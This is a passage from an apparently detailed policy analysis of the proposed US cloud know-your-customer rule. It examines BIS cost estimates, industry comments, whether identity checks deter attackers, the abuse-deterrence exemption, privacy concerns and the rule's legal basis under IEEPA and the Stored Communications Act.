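In both columns, keeping the written programme up to date surprisingly costs more than checking customers, which is the rule's main purpose.

Much of the range comes from the number of firms. BIS identified a core group of about 25 American providers and assumed for the low estimate that 20 of them would need to do new work on a CIP. For the high estimate, it added all 1,812 American firms that the Census Bureau classifies as telecommunications resellers, for a total of 1,837. BIS acknowledged that most of these resellers probably do not sell IaaS.

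i2Coalition thought BIS had used the wrong category. A better match, it argued, was the census category for computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting, with more than 17,000 entities. BIS's high estimate works out at about $93,500 per firm, so 17,000 firms would spend roughly $1.6 billion a year. That is best treated as a ceiling, since the category also includes data-processing businesses that may not rent out servers at all. But BIS's method could easily leave out small web hosts, which are much more likely to sell IaaS than a telephone reseller is.

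### How many customers BIS expected providers to check

BIS estimated that an employee would need 20 minutes on average to identify a customer, verify the information and keep the record. At 0.33 hours of an operations manager's time, each check would cost $38.94. BIS used a rate of $118 an hour, which is the average wage doubled to cover benefits and overheads.

Dividing the implementation totals by that figure shows how many checks BIS had in mind:

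- Low estimate: $77,880 ÷ $38.94 = 2,000 checks a year
- High estimate: $71,532,780 ÷ $38.94 = 1,837,000 checks a year

These are totals for the whole American industry. BIS assumed that each firm would have 100 new accounts a year in the low estimate and 1,000 in the high one, and multiplying those figures by 20 and 1,837 firms, respectively, produces the same totals. BIS gave no source for either per-firm figure.

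Even 1,000 new accounts a year is fewer than three a day. That may be reasonable for a small reseller, but BIS used the same figure for every firm, including the four large providers that it says dominate the market.

Providers do not generally publish how many new foreign accounts they open, but suppose one large provider opened a million in a year. At BIS's estimated price per account, the checks would cost $38.94 million. That is 500 times BIS's low estimate for the entire industry and more than half its high estimate. The checks would take 330,000 hours, or about 159 people working full time for a year.

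BIS counted only accounts "subject to the proposed rule", but a provider would also have to check somehow that its other customers are American. If this took five minutes of the same manager's time for each of a million American sign-ups, it would add about $9.8 million to the cost.

The estimate also covers only new accounts. According to the preamble, providers would collect information from existing customers as well, and their certifications would have to report foreign accounts whose holders they had not verified. A provider that has been in business for many years could have far more existing customers to check than new sign-ups in a year.

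BIS probably overestimated the cost of each check for a large provider, which would not have an operations manager spend 20 minutes on every customer. If software cleared 95 percent of the million foreign customers and staff spent 20 minutes on each of the rest, the labour would cost about $1.9 million, and the software would add to that. BIS also seems to have greatly underestimated the number of checks.

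For a small company, the problem is more likely to be the setup cost. BIS estimated that developing a CIP would take 80 hours of a manager's time and cost $9,440. The i2Coalition member's estimate of more than $1 million is over 100 times as large. It comes from a single unnamed company, and the filing does not break it down. But BIS plainly left out some real expenses, such as engineers to rebuild the sign-up process, a verification company's fee and a computer system to store the records securely.

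BIS considered exempting small firms but decided against it because attackers could switch to any unregulated provider, which is a fair reason. It did propose letting an American reseller adopt its supplier's CIP by agreement, which would save the reseller much of the design work. This wouldn't help a small host that runs its own servers, because it has no such supplier.

i2Coalition's figures for the number of customers have their own problems. It cited nearly 200 million live websites and "billions" of VPN users to show that BIS was wrong by many orders of magnitude. Both are worldwide totals of existing sites or users. What matters for the yearly cost is how many new foreign accounts American providers open, which would be a much smaller number. The comparison also assumes that BIS would apply the rule to content delivery networks and VPNs, so it shows how much money depends on the unclear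 definition.

CCIA warned that providers could no longer afford many of the services that some of them give away, such as encryption certificates for websites and protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic until it stops working. A provider can easily absorb a $39 check on a customer who spends thousands of dollars a year, but it can't recover that cost from a customer who pays nothing. The warning is plausible if providers would have to check each free user individually. That again depends on the preamble, because neither certificates nor attack protection let a customer run software.

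### Reviews at banks

i2Coalition compared BIS's figures with the experience of banks. It cited a 2022 survey in which a single KYC review cost between $500 and $4,500 and took between 31 and 210 days. Those costs are about 13 to 116 times BIS's $39.

Fenergo sells know-your-customer (KYC) software to financial institutions, so it benefits if manual reviews look slow and expensive. Its *Arduous client onboarding and KYC costing banks millions* (2022) describes a survey of more than 1,000 senior executives at corporate and institutional banks. Over half of these banks spent between $1,500 and $3,000 on each review. *KYC Trends 2022*, also from Fenergo, gives an average of $2,211 for a corporate client. Fenergo's *The Cost of KYC Compliance in Finance* reports that 40 percent of banks need 31 to 60 days to review "a single corporate client".

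These reviews have little in common with signing up one person who wants a small server. A corporate client may have several layers of ownership in different countries. Banks must also consider money laundering, including where a client's money comes from, while a cloud provider would only have to form a reasonable belief about who the customer is.

Comparing 60 days with BIS's 20 minutes is especially misleading because they do not measure the same thing. At BIS's rate of $118 an hour, $2,211 pays for about 19 hours of work, so most of a two-month review must be waiting, perhaps for the client to send documents. Nineteen hours is still 57 times as long as 20 minutes.

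The comparison with banks fits a cloud provider's business customers better, since the provider would have to find and verify their beneficial owners much as a bank does. Even a small share of such cases could change the total. If 1% of the million foreign customers needed a review at the bank average of $2,211, those 10,000 reviews would cost $22.1 million. The other 990,000 checks at BIS's price would cost $38.6 million, for a total of about $61 million. If every customer needed a bank-style review, the total would be $2.2 billion, but nothing in the proposal suggests that BIS wanted that.

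### BSA's proposals for a cheaper programme

BSA gave the most detailed list of ways to reduce the burden if BIS kept the CIP. It wanted BIS to drop the requirement to record where a customer will use the service, because one business may connect from dozens of places at once. It did not want providers to have to tell Commerce how many customers they have or describe their foreign customer base, since that information contains nothing about particular attackers. BSA also suggested exempting foreign governments that pose little risk, because the proposal makes no exception for government customers.

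The table above gives a rough idea of how much BSA's proposal on annual certifications would save. The certifications themselves account for only 4 percent of BIS's high cost estimate. But providers would have to review their programmes every year to certify them, and updating the programmes is the largest single item in the estimate. If a provider had to act only after a significant change, as BSA proposed, and could also skip the routine reviews, the saving might approach 46 percent.

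BSA argued that the government would save money too, because Commerce would otherwise have to hire many employees to read certifications that contained little new information. BIS had put the government's cost at $409,200 a year, assuming 500 notifications that would each take two officials ten hours apiece at $102.30 an hour. Those assumptions give 10,000 hours of work and a cost of $1,023,000. BIS's figure would pay for only 4,000 hours, and it did not explain the difference. If all 1,837 firms in the high estimate filed, the same method would give about $3.8 million.

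i2Coalition had a further suggestion for beneficial owners. Providers would not need to ask American customers about them. For a foreign company, a provider would comply if it asked at least twice around the time of sign-up and once a year after that, even if it received no answer. This would remove most of the cost of the hardest checks, but a company with something to hide could simply ignore the emails.

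BSA asked BIS to let customers use an account while the provider verifies them. Making them wait could lose sales, a cost BIS did not count, because a customer can often get a server from a foreign provider at once. The proposal was ambiguous about whether customers had to wait. It required providers to verify customers before opening an account, but also to set terms, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring, for customers who use an account during the check. BSA's request did not mention any such limits. An attacker who needs a server for a single afternoon could finish before the provider completed its check, so the change would be safe only with the limits BIS intended.

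## Whether identity checks stop attackers, and the exemption for abuse prevention

BIS did not know how many attacks ran through rented American servers, and it did not estimate the benefits of identity checks in dollars. It based its case on an account of how attackers and investigators work. Most commenters who rejected the checks relied on a competing account and offered hardly more data.

### What the records are for

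AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an archive copy of the regulation, lists two practical purposes. Providers would keep verified records of foreign customers "in order to facilitate law enforcement requests", and the rule is also meant to prevent foreigners from using American infrastructure for attacks. Identity checks could help with law enforcement requests reasonably well but still be bad at preventing attacks.

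Identity checks would help investigators because a provider with a working CIP could answer a subpoena with a name, an address, payment details and a log of the IP addresses used to run the account. Some of these details might be useful even if they were false. If the same telephone number or payment card appears on three accounts, for instance, the same people are probably behind all three.

Prevention depends on making it harder for attackers to return after a provider closes their accounts. An attacker can be back within minutes if the provider asks new customers only for an email address and a payment card, but needs a new identity for every account if the provider checks identities and keeps a record of them. However, each provider would run its own customer identification program (CIP), and the proposed rule would allow but not require providers to share threat information. An identity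 that one company had rejected might therefore still work at another.

### The advisory committee's finding

Opponents of the checks relied most on NSTAC, a panel of company executives that advises the White House. In December 2022 the White House asked it to study how foreign attackers abuse American infrastructure. NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) concluded that making providers verify foreign customers, as Trump's 2021 order proposed, "would be unlikely to decrease" the abuse.

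The committee reasoned that companies can't quickly and accurately tell foreign attackers from domestic ones. Many foreign attackers already disguise their activity as American, and a check aimed at foreigners gives them another reason to do so. Attackers working for foreign governments, who worry investigators most, are also the most likely to get past the check. Others might move to uncooperative providers abroad, and criminals who sell stolen identities would find more buyers.

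Government officials who briefed the committee disagreed. Some thought that KYC duties would standardise the data providers collect and make threats easier to monitor. At least one objected to a fixed list of data because the information investigators need varies from case to case. That official also had no data on whether the duties would help.

Nobody gave NSTAC a rigorous study of the question, and the committee acknowledged that it did not know how common the abuse was. i2Coalition presented the finding as a consequence of this lack of data, but a lack of data supports only "unknown". The word "unlikely" depends on the argument about evasion, which is plausible but had not been tested. i2Coalition had a stronger argument when it said that BIS, as the agency imposing the duty, needed evidence that the duty would work.

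The committee's membership also affects how much weight its finding deserves. Stephen Schmidt of Amazon and Hock Tan of Broadcom led the subcommittee that prepared the report. A working draft lists 35 leaders and members. Five worked for Amazon or its cloud business, and others came from Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Cloudflare, AT&T and Cisco. Two came from the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. Officials from the FBI, the Justice Department and BIS gave briefings but were not members. The minutes, NSTAC's *Member Conference Call* (2023), record that the full committee approved the report unanimously on 26 September 2023, with Scott Charney of Microsoft chairing.

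Companies that would have to carry out the identity checks helped write NSTAC's finding against the checks. Those companies also knew the business, and the subcommittee included people from security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and one from Goldman Sachs, which itself has to follow know-your-customer rules for banks. Still, when cloud associations cited NSTAC in 2024, they were partly citing their own members. The White House had also told the committee to keep to "a voluntary, private sector-driven operational model", which discouraged it from recommending a mandate.

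The committee was also judging an earlier version of the scheme. It assumed that providers would collect national identification numbers, which BIS later dropped. It complained that the checks might miss the customers of foreign resellers, a gap that Biden's order addressed a month after the vote. The argument about evasion applies to both versions.

According to the NSTAC minutes, Tan put the finding more cautiously when presenting it to members, saying that KYC requirements "alone" were not likely to reduce abuse. Many supporters of the checks could accept that. Commenters generally quoted the stronger written version, and i2Coalition went further, citing as the report's own view that checks can do "more harm than good". The report attributes that opinion to several of the people who briefed the committee.

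### Impostors and stolen accounts

The commenters' basic objection is that an identity check relies on the customer to tell the truth. Voci made this point for the US Chamber of Commerce, and ITIF added that the people the government most wants to find will try hardest to get around the check. They can use a false or stolen identity, have somebody else open the account, or avoid the sign-up check by taking over an account that an honest customer opened years ago. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a thriving criminal market in stolen cloud logins, often for accounts their owners no longer use.

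IST warned that an identity check that attackers can pass may create "a false sense of security". A provider might watch an account less closely after its holder has shown convincing identity documents.

CCIA and ITIF both cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that hid inside American critical infrastructure, as an example. The group took control of other people's routers and similar devices, used valid accounts, and kept its access to some victims for at least five years. An identity check at a cloud company would probably have done little to stop it. The example shows that the checks would miss attackers who don't rent servers, but it doesn't show how they would affect attackers who do.

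Voci argued from the speed of attacks, citing CrowdStrike's figure that intruders in 2023 took an average of 62 minutes, and about two minutes in the fastest case, to spread beyond the first machine they broke into. A subpoena for customer records could not stop an attack that fast, so identity records are no substitute for monitoring. The figure is less relevant to a check at sign-up, because an attacker has to rent the server before breaking in.

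### What a check could still achieve

Identity checks can still be worth having even if determined attackers get past them. IST said that identity requirements would be "a mere inconvenience" to sophisticated state actors, and few people would dispute that. But many attackers are ordinary criminals with less money and patience. An attacker who abandons fifty servers a month would need up to fifty usable identities a month, and each one costs money and might fail. Nobody in the docket discussed here tried to estimate how many criminals this would deter, so the number is unknown.

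Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the checks, expecting a well-designed CIP to help providers identify potentially malicious customers. They advised BIS to work with the companies to improve it, and cautioned that American checks could not achieve the wider goal while the rule did not cover foreign providers.

Some of the best evidence for keeping records comes from an appendix to the NSTAC report. Domain registrars used to publish more information about their customers. After European privacy law led them to publish less, investigators found it harder to link malicious domains to one another and see the full extent of an attacker's network. The information evidently helped even though attackers had reason to lie. It was also public, so security researchers could search all of it at once, whereas each company would hold its own CIP records and share them only after a legal request.

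Organisations that pursue online wrongdoers tended to favour record-keeping. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, many commenters in 2021 wanted data retention across a broad range of services, and many asked for rules restoring investigators' access to domain registration data. But few of the 2024 comments described here represent victims of hacking, so the docket contains little evidence of how often better records would have solved a case.

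Both sides expected some attackers to leave for foreign clouds, which isn't obviously bad for the United States. Attackers use American servers partly because they make foreign traffic look domestic. i2Coalition argued that a criminal could do the same damage from a used computer on public Wi-Fi, but if that computer is abroad, its traffic normally comes from abroad. An attacker who moves to a foreign server loses some of this cover. NSTAC noted that agencies that depend on American subpoenas would lose access to the provider's records, while intelligence agencies that collect information overseas might find new opportunities. The companies had a commercial reason to emphasize the losses.

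### How a provider would earn an exemption

Section 7.306 of the proposed rule sets out how a provider could replace the CIP with an abuse-deterrence programme (ADP). The provider would describe its programme in a written request to the Secretary of Commerce. The request could cover the whole company, one type of account or customer, or a foreign reseller.

The programme is mainly for handling red flags. BIS defined a red flag as "a pattern, practice, or specific activity" that suggests someone may be carrying out an attack. A new account that immediately starts probing thousands of outside machines would be an obvious example. The provider would need procedures to identify the flags relevant to its services, detect them and respond, perhaps by restricting or suspending the account. Senior staff would have to oversee the programme, and the provider would have to supervise its resellers.

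A consortium of providers might fix a weakness of separate CIPs, because a company that caught an attacker could warn the others. IST, which was studying the idea with the Cyber Threat Alliance, hoped that foreign providers in friendly countries might join voluntarily.

The Secretary could ask the applicant for more information and would consult other agencies before deciding. The decision would depend on the company's cooperation with investigators and on whether its abuse-prevention programme suited the size and nature of its business. An exempt provider would still have to file the AI reports. It would also have to keep its programme up to date with new threats and tell Commerce about significant changes to it.

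An ADP monitors what an account does rather than who opened it. It can therefore catch an American attacker, an impostor with flawless identity documents or someone using a stolen login, all of whom a CIP would probably miss. Providers told NSTAC that they already fight abuse this way, regardless of nationality. They compare an account's activity with its past behaviour and investigate outside complaints.

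Abuse detection also has limits. In arguing against the AI reports, i2Coalition said that providers cannot monitor what customers run on their servers. This is consistent with its praise for abuse detection only if attacks can be detected from outside, through network traffic, billing and complaints. Some surely can, but a server used to store stolen files may show few signs.

NSTAC also identified legal risks for providers that look for abuse. Signs of abuse are usually not conclusive, and a provider that shuts down an innocent customer by mistake has little legal protection. A provider that looks hard for abuse may also discover problems for which others then hold it liable, so companies, especially smaller ones, may prefer not to look.

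None of the industry filings described here gives figures for how much abuse such programmes stop. The associations demanded evidence for the CIP but offered little for the ADP. Leading providers already ran such programmes when the White House asked NSTAC to study the problem, so the programmes were evidently not enough to solve it.

The exemption would also give up part of the rule's first purpose, because a provider with a good ADP might close an attacker's account within minutes and still not know whose it was. BIS could have reduced this loss by requiring exempt providers to keep, but not verify, the payment details and connection logs they already collect.

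### Deadlines, standards and revocation

Many of the companies that favored an exemption doubted they could rely on the proposed one. CCIA predicted that providers would spend money on CIPs they considered useless, because the process for getting an exemption was so uncertain.

The first difficulty was that BIS expected to require a CIP within a year of the final rule but set no deadline for its own decisions on exemptions. If building a CIP took a year, as one i2Coalition member estimated, a small provider that applied for an exemption two months after the final rule would have to start building immediately, without waiting for an answer. By the time the Secretary granted the exemption, the provider might have spent most of the money the exemption was supposed to save.

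It was also unclear what would qualify for the exemption. The proposal named many things an ADP should address but did not say how much of each was enough. A law firm's summary on JD Supra mentions a "long list of requirements", while IST asked BIS to specify minimum elements. i2Coalition also objected that one risk factor, suspicious identity evidence, seemed to depend on the provider collecting such evidence. If so, the exemption would bring back much of the identity checking it was meant to remove. BIS could have settled this by saying that the factor covers only information a provider already has.

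The Secretary could revoke an exemption "at any time", and the proposal provided no notice, appeal or grace period. IST pointed out that a provider that lost its exemption would immediately be in breach because it had no CIP. The provider would then face penalties for each violation.

The table sets out the repairs that three commenters proposed.

| Problem | i2Coalition | Voci | IST |
|---|---|---|---|
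| No deadline for a decision | Publish a clear process and timetable | Publish a timetable; require no CIP during the review or an appeal; then allow at least two years to build one | Stop the one-year clock for the CIP while a provider makes a good-faith effort to set up an ADP |
| No clear standard | Give detailed standards, with examples of red flags and of acceptable reseller arrangements | Develop best practices with industry and guarantee an exemption to providers that follow them | Specify minimum elements and revise them over time |
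| Refusal or revocation | Set standards for revocation, with appeal and review | Give written reasons, a right of appeal and a chance to fix the programme | Provide due process and a reasonable chance to fix shortcomings |

Pausing the CIP deadline would solve the small provider's problem but could reward weak applications. Under Voci's version, if the review took six months and an appeal another six, a provider with an inadequate programme could go three years without an approved ADP or a CIP. IST's version offers some protection because it requires good faith and allows a shorter period, one year, after a failed attempt. A firm deadline for the Secretary's decision would give honest applicants an answer sooner and leave others less time to exploit the pause.

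Voci's guaranteed exemption would give companies the most certainty, but it would also reduce the Secretary's ability to reject a programme that follows the published practices on paper but catches few attackers. NSTAC had recommended that government and industry agree on a framework of best practices, which Commerce could use for the exemption, before Commerce imposed any duty to collect data. BIS published its proposal four months later without such a framework. It asked commenters to suggest standards, so it could still have added them to a final rule.

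The request for due process is the easiest to grant. Suddenly revoking an exemption would do little for security, because the provider would still need months to build a CIP and might neglect its ADP in the meantime. If a foreign attacker posed an urgent threat, the Secretary could use the proposed power to ban that person's accounts. Even without a formal appeal, a provider could perhaps challenge an arbitrary revocation in court, since courts have reviewed other agency decisions under the same emergency statute. But a lawsuit would be slow and expensive.

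ITIF and IST both wanted to reverse the proposal's structure. ITIF proposed broad, lasting exemptions for companies with good security and extra duties for those that did too little. IST wanted abuse prevention to be the normal route, with the CIP as the alternative. Some commenters in 2021 had opposed any exemptions as contrary to the purpose of Trump's order.

Their concern has some merit. The four largest providers could qualify most easily, and if they all did, most of the market would have no duty to verify anyone. BIS refused to exempt small firms because attackers would move to them. Attackers could also move to large exempt firms, unless those firms' programmes caught them at least as well as an identity check would. Neither BIS nor the industry had a way to measure that.

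## Personal data and the limits of emergency powers

An identity check leaves the provider with records about every foreign customer who passes it. Civil-liberties groups objected to these records, and several commenters argued that the AI reports would break a federal privacy law. Two trade associations also questioned whether the emergency statute, IEEPA, gave Commerce the power to impose the scheme.

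### What a provider would keep

Under the proposed rule, a provider would have to keep each foreign customer's name, address, contact details and payment details, and the IP address, date and time of each use of the account. Section 7.302(e) would also require it to keep a copy or description of every document it relied on, the results of its other checks, and an explanation of how it resolved any serious discrepancy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted providers to hold all of these records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.

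The two-year retention period starts when the account closes, so providers would have to keep the earliest records much longer. If a customer opened an account in 2025 and closed it in 2030, the provider would have to keep the record of the first login until 2032.

BIS chose a two-year retention period because investigators might not suspect an account until later, but it gave no data on how much later. BSA, which wanted a maximum of 90 days, cited guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, itself part of Commerce, that organisations should keep personal information only as long as they need it. That guidance doesn't show how long is enough, since providers would be keeping the records for investigations that may start late. Ninety days is probably too short, because intrusions can last for years, as Volt Typhoon's did. If a victim discovered one after six months, the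 provider would already have deleted the attacker's records.

CDT suggested keeping fewer kinds of data for less time. As a compromise, a provider could delete passport copies soon after checking them but keep payment details and connection logs, which are more useful for linking accounts.

BIS had already dropped the collection of national identification numbers called for in Trump's order, saying it was unduly burdensome and unnecessary for verifying identity. This helps less than it seems to, because a provider that copies a passport also copies its number. Requiring providers to record a description of the passport instead of a copy would fix that.

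American accounts would be exempt from record-keeping, but CDT expected many providers to keep copies of Americans' documents anyway, to show an auditor they had checked. Given the penalties, that seems likely. BIS asked for comments on secure deletion of this data but did not propose to require it. CDT wanted the rule to list acceptable evidence and make providers promptly destroy the documents after checking them. Providers would lose little by this, since they could keep a short note of what they had seen.

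CDT probably overstated how many Americans would need a passport. It argued that a driving licence cannot prove that someone is a US person, because foreign visitors can get one. But the proposed definition of a US person includes anyone located in the United States, so a licence with an American address would be at least some evidence.

### European and American privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose and to delete it when they no longer need it. American providers with customers in Europe have to follow the GDPR as well as American law. CDT and CCIA both argued that the proposed records would conflict with the GDPR's principle of data minimisation.

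Commenters had raised the issue in 2021, and BIS answered in one sentence of the preamble. It said it had tried to make the rule consistent with national and international obligations, so that the information collected would either not be protected by law or fall under "relevant exemptions," which it did not name.

The first reason is hard to accept, because names and home addresses are personal data under the GDPR. The second is uncertain. The GDPR lets a company process data to meet a legal obligation, but the obligation must come from EU law or a member state's law, so an American regulation would not count. A provider would probably have to rely on its "legitimate interests", such as preventing fraud, and show that the customer's interests do not outweigh them. It could perhaps justify keeping basic details about someone who rents a powerful server. It would be harder to justify keeping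 years of login records and a passport copy for every European with a small website, and BIS left providers to take that risk.

The objection about American state laws is weaker. CCIA counted sixteen states with comprehensive consumer privacy laws and predicted conflicts with many of them, but it identified no specific conflict. BIS's answer about exemptions works well here, because these laws generally allow companies to do what federal law requires. A valid federal regulation also overrides any state law that conflicts with it.

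CCIA also saw a tension between the proposal and a March 2024 Justice Department notice about countries of concern getting access to large quantities of Americans' personal data. It argued that the information in a customer identification programme (CIP) would count as "sensitive data" under that notice, and that collecting more of it would give foreign adversaries more to steal. As CCIA describes the notice, though, a provider could comply with both by holding the data and keeping it away from those countries. The practical risk comes mainly from Americans' records, so CDT's proposed deletion duty would remove much of that risk.

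### Thieves, governments and people who need anonymity

CDT, BSA, GNI and the Consumer Choice Center all warned that the records would attract attackers. Providers already hold many customers' names and card details, so the added risk comes mostly from identity documents, ownership information and long access logs. The risk would be greatest at small hosts, which would have to store the same kinds of data as a hyperscaler with far less money for security.

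BIS proposed that each CIP limit access to the records to employees who need them and protect the records with encryption "and/or other methods". These measures would protect against curious employees and some thieves, but BIS set no minimum security standard. It asked commenters whether there were best practices for storing such data.

The proposed limit on sharing is even weaker. A provider could give the records to third parties only if this was consistent with the rule or "lawful". Taken literally, this prohibits only sharing that another law already prohibits. It would not stop a foreign government from obtaining the records with a valid order under its own law, which was one of CCIA's concerns.

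BIS also asked whether companies had privacy-protecting ways to verify customers. For example, an outside firm might examine a passport and tell the provider only that it was genuine. But the provider would still have to collect the full name, address and other details on the minimum list. The proposal's more detailed provisions on "privacy-preserving data sharing and analytics" are part of the abuse-deterrence programme, so they would not reduce what a provider collects under a CIP.

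Identity checks could harm people hiding from their own governments even if nobody steals the records. i2Coalition argued that the checks would discourage people under repressive regimes from using VPNs and other privacy services, and that providers might have to refuse those they could not verify. A narrower definition of IaaS would exempt customers of commercial VPNs from the checks, but not a dissident who rents a small server to run a private VPN or publish a website, because the rule is meant to cover such rentals.

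BIS had no good answer to this problem. Its proposal required procedures to help honest customers who fail a check, but these would not help someone afraid to give a name at all. An exemption for journalists and activists would need some way to tell them from attackers posing as them, which would probably mean another identity check. BIS could have reduced the harm by having providers collect less data and delete it sooner, but it could not have removed the harm while keeping the CIP.

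CCIA feared that foreign governments would copy the American rule to identify dissidents, journalists and human-rights workers. Repressive governments do not need an American example to do this, but having one would make US objections less convincing.

The Consumer Choice Center argued that the proposal violated the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, and the constitutional guarantee of due process. It objected to providers keeping customers' data and notifying law enforcement without a court order or suspicion of a crime. But the CIP records would stay with the provider, and investigators would need a subpoena or other legal demand to get them. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that made banks keep customer records. Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, it held that customers had no Fourth Amendment protection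 for records held by their bank. The constitutional argument against record-keeping is therefore weak. That conclusion does not extend to sending customers' details to Commerce, because a federal law covers that disclosure.

### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs access to emails and other messages held by service providers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022). It also protects records about customers. Six days before the comment period closed, Salgado and Litt (2024) argued in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* that the AI reports would conflict with the act. Salgado had been Google's director of law enforcement and information security, and Litt had been the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence.

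The act covers companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services", which is very close to the definition of IaaS. It bars them from disclosing customer records to the government without legal process, the customer's consent or another narrow exception. An AI report would give Commerce a customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses without a subpoena. Salgado and Litt pointed out that Commerce had not mentioned this problem.

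BSA set out the legal process the government would need to obtain each part of a report. The government can get basic details about a customer with a subpoena. It needs a court order for other records, which would probably include the dates and size of a training run, and a warrant for anything that reveals the contents of communications. CDT, USCBC and GNI also raised the conflict. CDT cited Salgado and Litt's article, so the agreement is not entirely independent, but the reading closely follows the statute's wording.

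Commerce's best reply is that IEEPA expressly allows the president to require people to keep records and submit reports on the transactions it covers. But IEEPA is the older and more general of the two laws, and courts usually give effect to a later, more specific one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress added an exception for disclosures that prevent imminent death or serious injury. Salgado and Litt noted that Congress could also have added one for presidentially declared emergencies but did not.

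Commerce might be able to avoid the problem by forbidding providers to rent very large amounts of computing power to foreigners who do not first consent to a report. CDT said that the consent exception did not apply to the proposal as written, and a court might doubt whether consent forced by the government is really consent. BSA's idea of having customers report directly to the government is safer, because the provider would not disclose any records.

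CDT accepted that the Stored Communications Act does not prevent the government from requiring providers to keep records. It is less clear whether the Act allows the annual certifications. They might raise the same problem as the AI reports if their details about unverified foreign accounts identified a customer.

### Whether IEEPA reaches Americans

The industry's other legal arguments concerned Commerce's authority and procedure. No court has ruled on these arguments as they apply to this proposal, because Commerce never issued a final rule for anyone to challenge.

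IEEPA lets the president regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. CCIA and i2Coalition argued that the proposal went further, because a provider would have to question every customer to find the foreign ones. They said Commerce has no power over an American renting a server from an American company, because that transaction involves no foreign interest.

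Both relied on *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), which arose from the Iran hostage crisis. The Supreme Court held that IEEPA did not authorise President Reagan to suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, because the claims were not transactions in Iranian property. But the Court upheld the suspension because Congress had long accepted that presidents could settle such claims. The case supports the associations' reading of the statute, but it also illustrates courts' reluctance to overrule presidents in an emergency.

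The best counter-argument is that asking who a customer is does not amount to regulating Americans' transactions. Companies already check customers' names, including Americans' names, against the Treasury's sanctions lists, because they cannot otherwise avoid doing business with the people on them. IEEPA's record-keeping provision also covers information needed to enforce the president's other powers under the statute.

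Commerce would probably win in court if it required only a light check on Americans. Its case would be weaker if it made providers keep Americans' documents, or if it adopted the stricter reading of its text, under which Americans must pass the full verification procedure to qualify for the exemption. Commerce could have avoided most of the legal risk by having providers collect less data from Americans and then delete it, as privacy groups already wanted.

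### Whether the rule regulates information

Congress has amended IEEPA to stop presidents from using it to regulate, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format or medium of transmission. CCIA quoted a 1994 congressional report as evidence that lawmakers meant this exception to be broad. It argued that content delivery networks, proxies and domain name resolution carry information across borders, so a rule covering them would indirectly regulate that information. i2Coalition added that identity checks would make it more expensive to provide these services to foreigners.

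*TikTok v. Trump* (2020), which i2Coalition cited for another purpose, gives this argument more support than either association mentioned. In that case, a federal district court in Washington blocked Commerce from banning services to the video app TikTok, including web hosting and content delivery. The court found that the bans probably violated the exception because they had the effect of stopping people from exchanging videos and other material.

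However, those were bans aimed at one platform. A CIP would apply regardless of what a customer publishes, and customers who passed the check could keep using the service. Almost any regulation of a communications company raises the cost of sending information. If that were enough to trigger the exception, IEEPA could hardly apply to such companies. The argument is also weak for a server that someone rents to attack a hospital or train a model.

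The associations' argument would be stronger against the special measures. If the Secretary of Commerce banned everyone in a country from American cloud accounts, many people there would lose the servers they publish on, and the case would look much more like TikTok's. Removing content delivery networks and proxies from the definition would reduce the risk for the CIP but not for such a ban.

### Binding conditions without public comment

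BIS planned to issue "interpretive rules" later to define the technical conditions that make an AI model reportable. The Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies issue such rules without public notice and comment, because they only explain what an existing law or regulation means. i2Coalition argued that these conditions would need notice and comment because they would create a legal duty by determining which transactions a company must report under threat of penalties. CCIA did not make this argument in its separate filing.

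BIS had called its future determination a "binding interpretation", which helped i2Coalition's case. *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996), which i2Coalition cited on the value of public comment, also supports that case. A regulation required sturdy enclosures for dangerous animals, and the department later told its inspectors to require fences at least eight feet high. The appeals court held that the department could not derive that number from the regulation's general words and needed notice and comment to impose it. A numerical threshold for computing power would have much the same weakness.

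Commerce could reply that its proposal already defined a dual-use foundation model in some detail, so the later rules would have a definition to interpret. It could also invoke the exemption for military and foreign affairs functions. Trump's order ruled out that exemption for the identity checks, but Biden's order only told the Secretary to determine the technical conditions and update them. Commerce might therefore have had more freedom in setting those conditions than on the rest of the rule.

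i2Coalition still had the better argument, since the conditions would settle who had to file a report. The flaw would have been easy to fix. BIS could have published its first set of conditions for comment before the reporting duty began, and used an emergency procedure if a later update was urgent.

i2Coalition also argued that the proposal was "arbitrary and capricious", because BIS had defined IaaS too vaguely, underestimated the costs and offered no substantial evidence of benefits. Courts tend to defer to the government on national security, but they do expect an explanation. BIS's unsourced assumption of 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year for each provider would be difficult to defend. If BIS had kept that assumption in a final rule without answering the comments about it, this might have been the industry's most promising challenge to the CIP.

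A successful challenge might have forced BIS only to rewrite its definition of IaaS, without ending the whole scheme. i2Coalition cited *Hikvision v. FCC* (2024), in which an appeals court upheld restrictions on Chinese surveillance cameras but sent back the regulator's definition of critical infrastructure as too broad.

### Later decisions

In June 2024, two months after comments closed, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that courts must decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means instead of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation. That would make it harder for Commerce to defend a broad reading of IEEPA, although the express power to require records would remain.

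In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held that the president's power under IEEPA to "regulate . . . importation" does not include tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The vote was 6–3. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, the Court distinguished the power to regulate imports from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Supreme Court Invalidates Executive Tariffs Under IEEPA* adds that the Court compared tariffs with the other powers listed in the same part of the statute and found that none of those powers included raising revenue.

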